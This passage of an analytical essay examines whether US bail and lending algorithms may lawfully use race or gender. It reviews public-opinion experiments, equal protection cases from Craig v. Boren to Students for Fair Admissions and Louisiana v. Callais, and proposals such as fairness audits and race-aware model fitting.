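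This would help explain why telling people that hiring or bail decisions had long been unjust made no detectable difference, since such a message may not change anyone's mind about who suffers from injustice. The evidence for hiring is weaker because Lima and colleagues recruited the people who read about injustice a week later than the others, so the assignment wasn't entirely random. In the bail experiment they recruited everyone at the same time and again found no effect.

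Nyarko and colleagues asked participants about their political affiliation but report no results by party. This seems to be a serious gap, because Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) found that political views and personal experience influence which facts people think a bail algorithm can fairly use.

*Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) found a large gap between Democrats and Republicans. In the study, 1,975 Americans chose between two algorithms for loans, insurance or healthcare. One left out protected characteristics but made more mistakes about a disadvantaged group, and the other removed this disparity but was less accurate overall. Democrats had a 66% chance of choosing the algorithm that removed the disparity, compared with 33% for Republicans and 54% for independents.

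People in all three political groups responded to the numbers they were shown, further evidence that few people treat blinding as an absolute rule. Support for the algorithm that removed the disparity was 65% when it was 5 points less accurate and 39% when it was 20 points less accurate. In a follow-up, 594 people saw how many qualified men and women a bank would wrongly refuse. The chance that they chose the algorithm that removed the disparity fell from 83% when it was 2 points less accurate to 15% when it was 15 points less accurate. The same people answered at every level of accuracy, so many of them must have changed their choice between levels.

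The trade-off was different in Nyarko and colleagues' passage, where using race made the tool more accurate and also helped Black defendants. Republicans might find that combination easier to accept. But the average of about 0 among people who read the passage could also mean that Democrats had come to support the race-specific tool while Republicans still opposed it. If so, getting such a tool adopted in a Republican state would be much harder than the average suggests.

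## What US law allows, and what became of the authors' proposal

A legislature that adopted a race-specific tool would still have to defend it in court. The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution limits how governments, including courts that decide on bail, may treat people differently. In 2020, as Nyarko and colleagues pointed out, the Supreme Court had never ruled on an algorithm that used a protected characteristic, so lawyers had to reason from other cases.

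Judges apply strict scrutiny when a government uses race. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that its use of race is narrowly tailored to that interest. Judges apply intermediate scrutiny when a government uses gender, and the government must then show an important interest and a rule substantially related to it. Neither test bans these uses completely. In 2020, the leading example of a permitted use of race was *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), in which the Supreme Court let a public law school consider race as part of an individual assessment of each applicant, because a diverse student body has educational benefits. Public bodies could also sometimes use race to remedy their own past discrimination.

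### A man's complaint about his risk score

The closest ruling on an algorithm concerned gender. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a man objected to the use of COMPAS, the commercial risk score, at his sentencing, partly because it took gender into account. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Court of Appeals certifies issues challenging use of COMPAS assessments at sentencing* (2015), the lower court had framed the question as one of due process, the right to fair legal procedures.

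Loomis lost, and no justice dissented. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the court reasoned that including gender makes a tool more accurate because men reoffend more often. It added that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his gender. The court declined to decide whether the tool violated equal protection, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

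Accuracy might not be enough in an equal protection case. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) discusses *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the Supreme Court struck down a higher drinking age for men. Police had arrested 2% of men in the age group for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of women, but the Court thought this too weak a basis for the rule. It later held that pension plans could not charge women more, or pay them less, on the grounds that women live longer. The pension rulings rested on employment law, so they don't settle what a bail court may do. They do show that the Court can accept a statistic as true and still reject its use.

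A gender-specific risk tool is easier to defend than the gender-specific drinking age was. The drinking rule restricted all young men, although 98% of them had no arrest for drunk driving. A risk tool uses gender only to adjust an estimate that already reflects each person's record, and the remaining gap between men and women can be large.

### The audit and the firefighters

Nyarko and colleagues propose an audit in which developers build two versions of a tool, one that uses the protected characteristic and one that is blind to it, and compare how the protected group fares under each. The government would adopt the version that uses the characteristic if it benefited that group, and otherwise the blind one. Because ending the taboo could help disguise intentional discrimination, they also suggest making blinding the default and requiring strong evidence from policymakers who want to depart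 from it.

The audit would catch a tool trained on rearrests that used race to raise Black defendants' scores, because the tool would release fewer of them. But the audit tests whether the group benefits, not whether the scores are accurate, so a tool that released more Black defendants by underestimating their risk would pass. The high standard of proof could rule this out if it covered accuracy, but the researchers don't say what policymakers would have to prove.

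They do see a legal obstacle in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven held a promotion exam for firefighters, found that no Black candidate had scored high enough for promotion, and threw out the results. It feared a disparate impact claim, which challenges a neutral practice that burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued and won because the city had acted on the candidates' race without a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable.

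Nyarko and colleagues give three reasons why an audit might survive anyway:

- The Court decided *Ricci* under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, and expressly declined to say what the Constitution required.
- The firefighters had studied for months, expecting the city to use the results. A government could avoid creating such expectations by announcing that it wants to reduce inequality.
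- New Haven acted after the candidates had taken the exam. Developers can compare tools on old cases, without using information about the defendants whom their choice will affect.

The points about expectations and timing are good, but the point about Title VII may hurt the proposal more than it helps. Title VII makes employers liable for unjustified disparate impact, so New Haven could argue that it was trying to avoid liability. A state defending a race-specific bail tool might not have even that argument, because the Supreme Court has held since 1976 that unequal effects alone don't violate the Equal Protection Clause.

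### Choosing a tool and scoring a defendant

Under the proposal, the government first chooses between tools by their effect on a racial group. If it chooses the race-specific tool, it then uses each defendant's race to calculate a score. The government could take the first step without the second by comparing several race-blind tools.

Ho and Xiang thought in 2020 that courts would probably treat most methods of making algorithms fairer as affirmative action. A lender that sets a different credit score cutoff for Black applicants, for instance, does much the same thing as the university that gave minority applicants extra points in *Gratz*.

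Pauline Kim replies in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that lawyers should first ask whether a given method discriminates at all. Suppose supervisors have rated Black employees lower than equally productive colleagues, and a developer therefore deletes the ratings from a hiring model's training data. The developer has thought about race, but white applicants were never entitled to benefit from biased ratings. There is also no single correct model to compare the new one with. Deleting one person's record from the training data can change the result for someone else, so a rejected applicant can't easily show that attention to race caused the rejection.

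Black, Koepke, Kim and colleagues (2024) take this further in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, arguing that because many models are about equally accurate but affect groups differently, employers, lenders and landlords should have to look for the less discriminatory ones. Their main example is Upstart, a lending company whose model approved Black applicants less often than white ones. An independent monitor tried every combination of the model's existing inputs, among other changes, and found versions with smaller disparities whose performance fell within the original's margin of uncertainty. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would make the model unacceptably less accurate.

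In their view this search is not affirmative action, because a developer who compares models by their racial impact isn't deciding any applicant's case by race.

That defence doesn't cover a race-specific score. In an invented example, a Black man and a white man each have three prior arrests, and the tool puts the Black man's risk at 30% and the white man's at 45%. With a cutoff of 40%, the white man stays in jail, but the tool would have recommended his release if he were Black. His race therefore decides his case, even if the government chose the tool carefully.

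One defence is that race is just one input among many. Ho and Xiang doubt that a court would accept this, since the university in *Gratz* also considered grades, test scores and much else. Kim offers a better argument. If unstable housing predicts reoffending for white defendants but not for Black ones, a model must use race to weigh housing correctly. The effect of race then depends on each person's housing, and it need not favour one race overall. Kim also cites a footnote in *Bakke*, a 1978 case on university admissions, in which Justice Powell suggested that there may be no "preference" at all when race only corrects established inaccuracies in predicting academic performance.

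Kim admits that this area of law is uncertain. The argument also fits the housing example better than the arrests example. Correcting for unequal policing would tend to lower Black defendants' scores and raise white defendants' scores at every level of criminal record. That looks like systematically favouring one race, which Kim thinks triggers strict scrutiny. The audit makes this harder to deny, because the government would adopt the race-specific tool only if it helped Black defendants.

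### Using race to build the tool but not to score people

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, propose a compromise. Their method first fits a model that includes race:

risk = *a* + *b* × criminal record + *c* × race

It then scores everyone with the same value for race, the population average. Two defendants with the same record therefore get the same score, but the weight on the record, *b*, differs from the weight in an ordinary blind tool. In their invented data, having a record adds 70.7 percentage points to the predicted risk of missing a court date when the model leaves out race, but only 54.1 points when it includes race. This is because a blind model uses criminal record partly as a stand-in for race.

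This is legally safer than a race-specific score, but it gives up the correction that participants in the experiment read about.

Yang and Dobbie's other method fits the model to white defendants only and then applies it to everyone. If three arrests indicate a higher risk in a white man than in a Black man, this method would overstate the Black man's risk even more than an ordinary blind tool does. But when they tested both methods on data from New York City's pretrial system, each substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms.

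### From *Grutter* to "our colorblind Constitution"

*Grutter* lost its force in 2023, when the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (SFFA). *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) quotes the Court's finding that the programmes lacked measurable objectives and "meaningful end points", used race "in a negative manner" and involved stereotyping.

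A race-specific risk tool would do better than the universities on some of these points. Developers can measure its accuracy if they have good data on crime, and they could remove race once it stopped improving predictions. But the tool would use race very directly against some white defendants, by keeping them in jail. A judge might also call it stereotyping to estimate a defendant's risk from the average for his race.

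The Court did allow universities to consider how race had affected an individual applicant's life. By analogy, a defence lawyer might argue that a client's arrests reflect how police treat Black men in the neighbourhood, and a judge could weigh that evidence without using a race-specific score.

In 2022, before the ruling, Kim expected the Court to limit its reasoning to higher education. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) describes how hostility to race-conscious policy has since spread in both the executive branch and the courts. In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to use disparate impact liability as little as possible. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the disparate impact part of its rules under Title VI, the law against discrimination in federally funded programmes.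 Private citizens had been unable to sue under that part of the rules since 2001, so they had depended on agencies to enforce it. Neither change forbids a state to compare two risk tools, but states now have less reason to fear federal action if they don't look for disparities.

*Louisiana v. Callais*, which the Supreme Court decided in April 2026, is a bigger threat to the proposal. Louisiana had added a second majority-Black district to its congressional map after lower courts found that having only one probably violated the Voting Rights Act by diluting Black votes. Congress had amended the Act in 1982 so that voters could win by showing discriminatory results, without proving intent. The Court ruled that the alleged dilution did not justify the second district, and that judges should concentrate on evidence of present-day intentional discrimination. Justice Kagan objected in dissent that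 the majority was turning a test of effects into a test of purpose. Five weeks later, in an unsigned order applying *Callais*, a majority of the Court for the first time referred approvingly to "our colorblind Constitution."

In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, issued two opinions. One concluded that federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race. The other concluded that the main federal law on credit discrimination doesn't create disparate impact liability. Yunsieg Kim and Jacob Eisler (2026) note in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that these opinions don't bind courts and that a later administration can overrule them.

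These developments threaten the choice between tools as well as the race-specific score. Banks and colleagues imagine an employer who finds that a screening model selects white applicants much more often than Black ones and retrains it to narrow the gap. They think a court could treat this as racial discrimination, even though the new model might not use race to score anyone. An employer who never checked for a gap would face less legal risk on this point.

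This is a prediction, and Banks and colleagues hope the courts will reject it. *Callais* was about electoral districts and left the disparate impact provisions of employment and housing law in place. Justice Alito has argued that a race-neutral school admissions policy can be intentional discrimination if officials adopted it to change the school's racial make-up, but he was dissenting from the Court's refusal to hear the case. Lawyers can therefore still use Black and colleagues' argument for comparing models, though with less confidence than in 2024.

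### The case for colorblindness

Supporters of colorblindness doubt that governments can be trusted to know which uses of race are harmless. In 2007 the Court struck down a Seattle plan that used race to integrate schools. It rejected the distinction between good and harmful racial classifications and added, "History should teach greater humility." An exception for compelling interests also relies on judges to assess the government's claims well. In the 1940s the justices upheld the forced relocation of Japanese Americans because they accepted the government's claim that it was necessary for national security.

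Another argument concerns fairness to the individual. In *Ricci*, Justice Scalia wrote that disparate impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales" because it often requires employers to examine outcomes by race and act on what they find. He regarded that as discrimination too. On this view, New Haven could not discard the exam because the high scorers were white, just as it could not have done so because they were Black. The SFFA majority added that because the Constitution "deals in substance, not shadows", governments may not do indirectly what it forbids them to do directly.

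The white man in the invented example could make the same complaint, since he would be in jail partly because of what other white men with his record had done. One reply is that every risk score judges people by what others have done, including others of the same age. But governments have a much worse history of sorting people by race than by age, which is a reason to treat race differently.

Defenders of the audit who justify the race-specific tool by its accuracy will also struggle to explain why a court should not use race when doing so makes scores more accurate by raising them for Black defendants. They can avoid this problem by allowing race only when it helps Black defendants, as the audit does, but that relies on a distinction between helpful and harmful uses of race that the Court has rejected.

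Ho and Xiang suggested a narrower justification, based on cases about government contracts. A public body may use race to remedy discrimination it was responsible for, if it has strong evidence and matches the remedy to the harm. This seems to be the best remaining argument for a race-specific bail tool, since Banks and colleagues read *Callais* as still allowing governments to consider race to counter intentional discrimination. A state would have to show that its police had arrested Black people because of their race, and then limit the adjustment to the effect of those arrests. Kim doubts this approach will often succeed, because such intent is hard to prove and governments don't want to collect evidence that could expose them to lawsuits.

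### What a state could still do

Gender is different because the legal test is easier to meet and the evidence is better. *Callais* and SFFA were both about race, and Justice Gorsuch restated in his SFFA concurrence that classifications by sex receive intermediate scrutiny. A state could claim an important interest in not jailing women who are unlikely to reoffend, and it could use its own data to show that a gender-blind tool overestimates their risk. A man would probably challenge a gender-specific tool, as Loomis did, and *Craig* would be a precedent in his favor. The state would still have a reasonable chance of winning, which it probably would not have with a race-specific tool.

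For race, a state could change the tool for everyone. If it thinks that drug arrests reflect policing more than danger, it could remove them from the tool's inputs or stop counting them as reoffending when it trains the model. Kim considers it defensible to remove unreliable inputs and to choose a less biased outcome to predict, because neither involves deciding anyone's case by race. Black defendants would benefit most if police arrest them most readily. But the tool would also lose whatever information drug arrests provide about white defendants. After *Callais*, the state would be wise to justify such a change by the quality of the data rather than by the racial results.

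Legislators can make these choices, and public opinion may influence legislators. This is what Nyarko and colleagues mean when they say that group-specific tools "may be politically viable". But a single defendant can challenge a race-specific score, and a judge who applies strict scrutiny won't uphold it just because voters find it acceptable. Even the lawyers in the survey said only which tool they preferred, not which one they thought a court would uphold.
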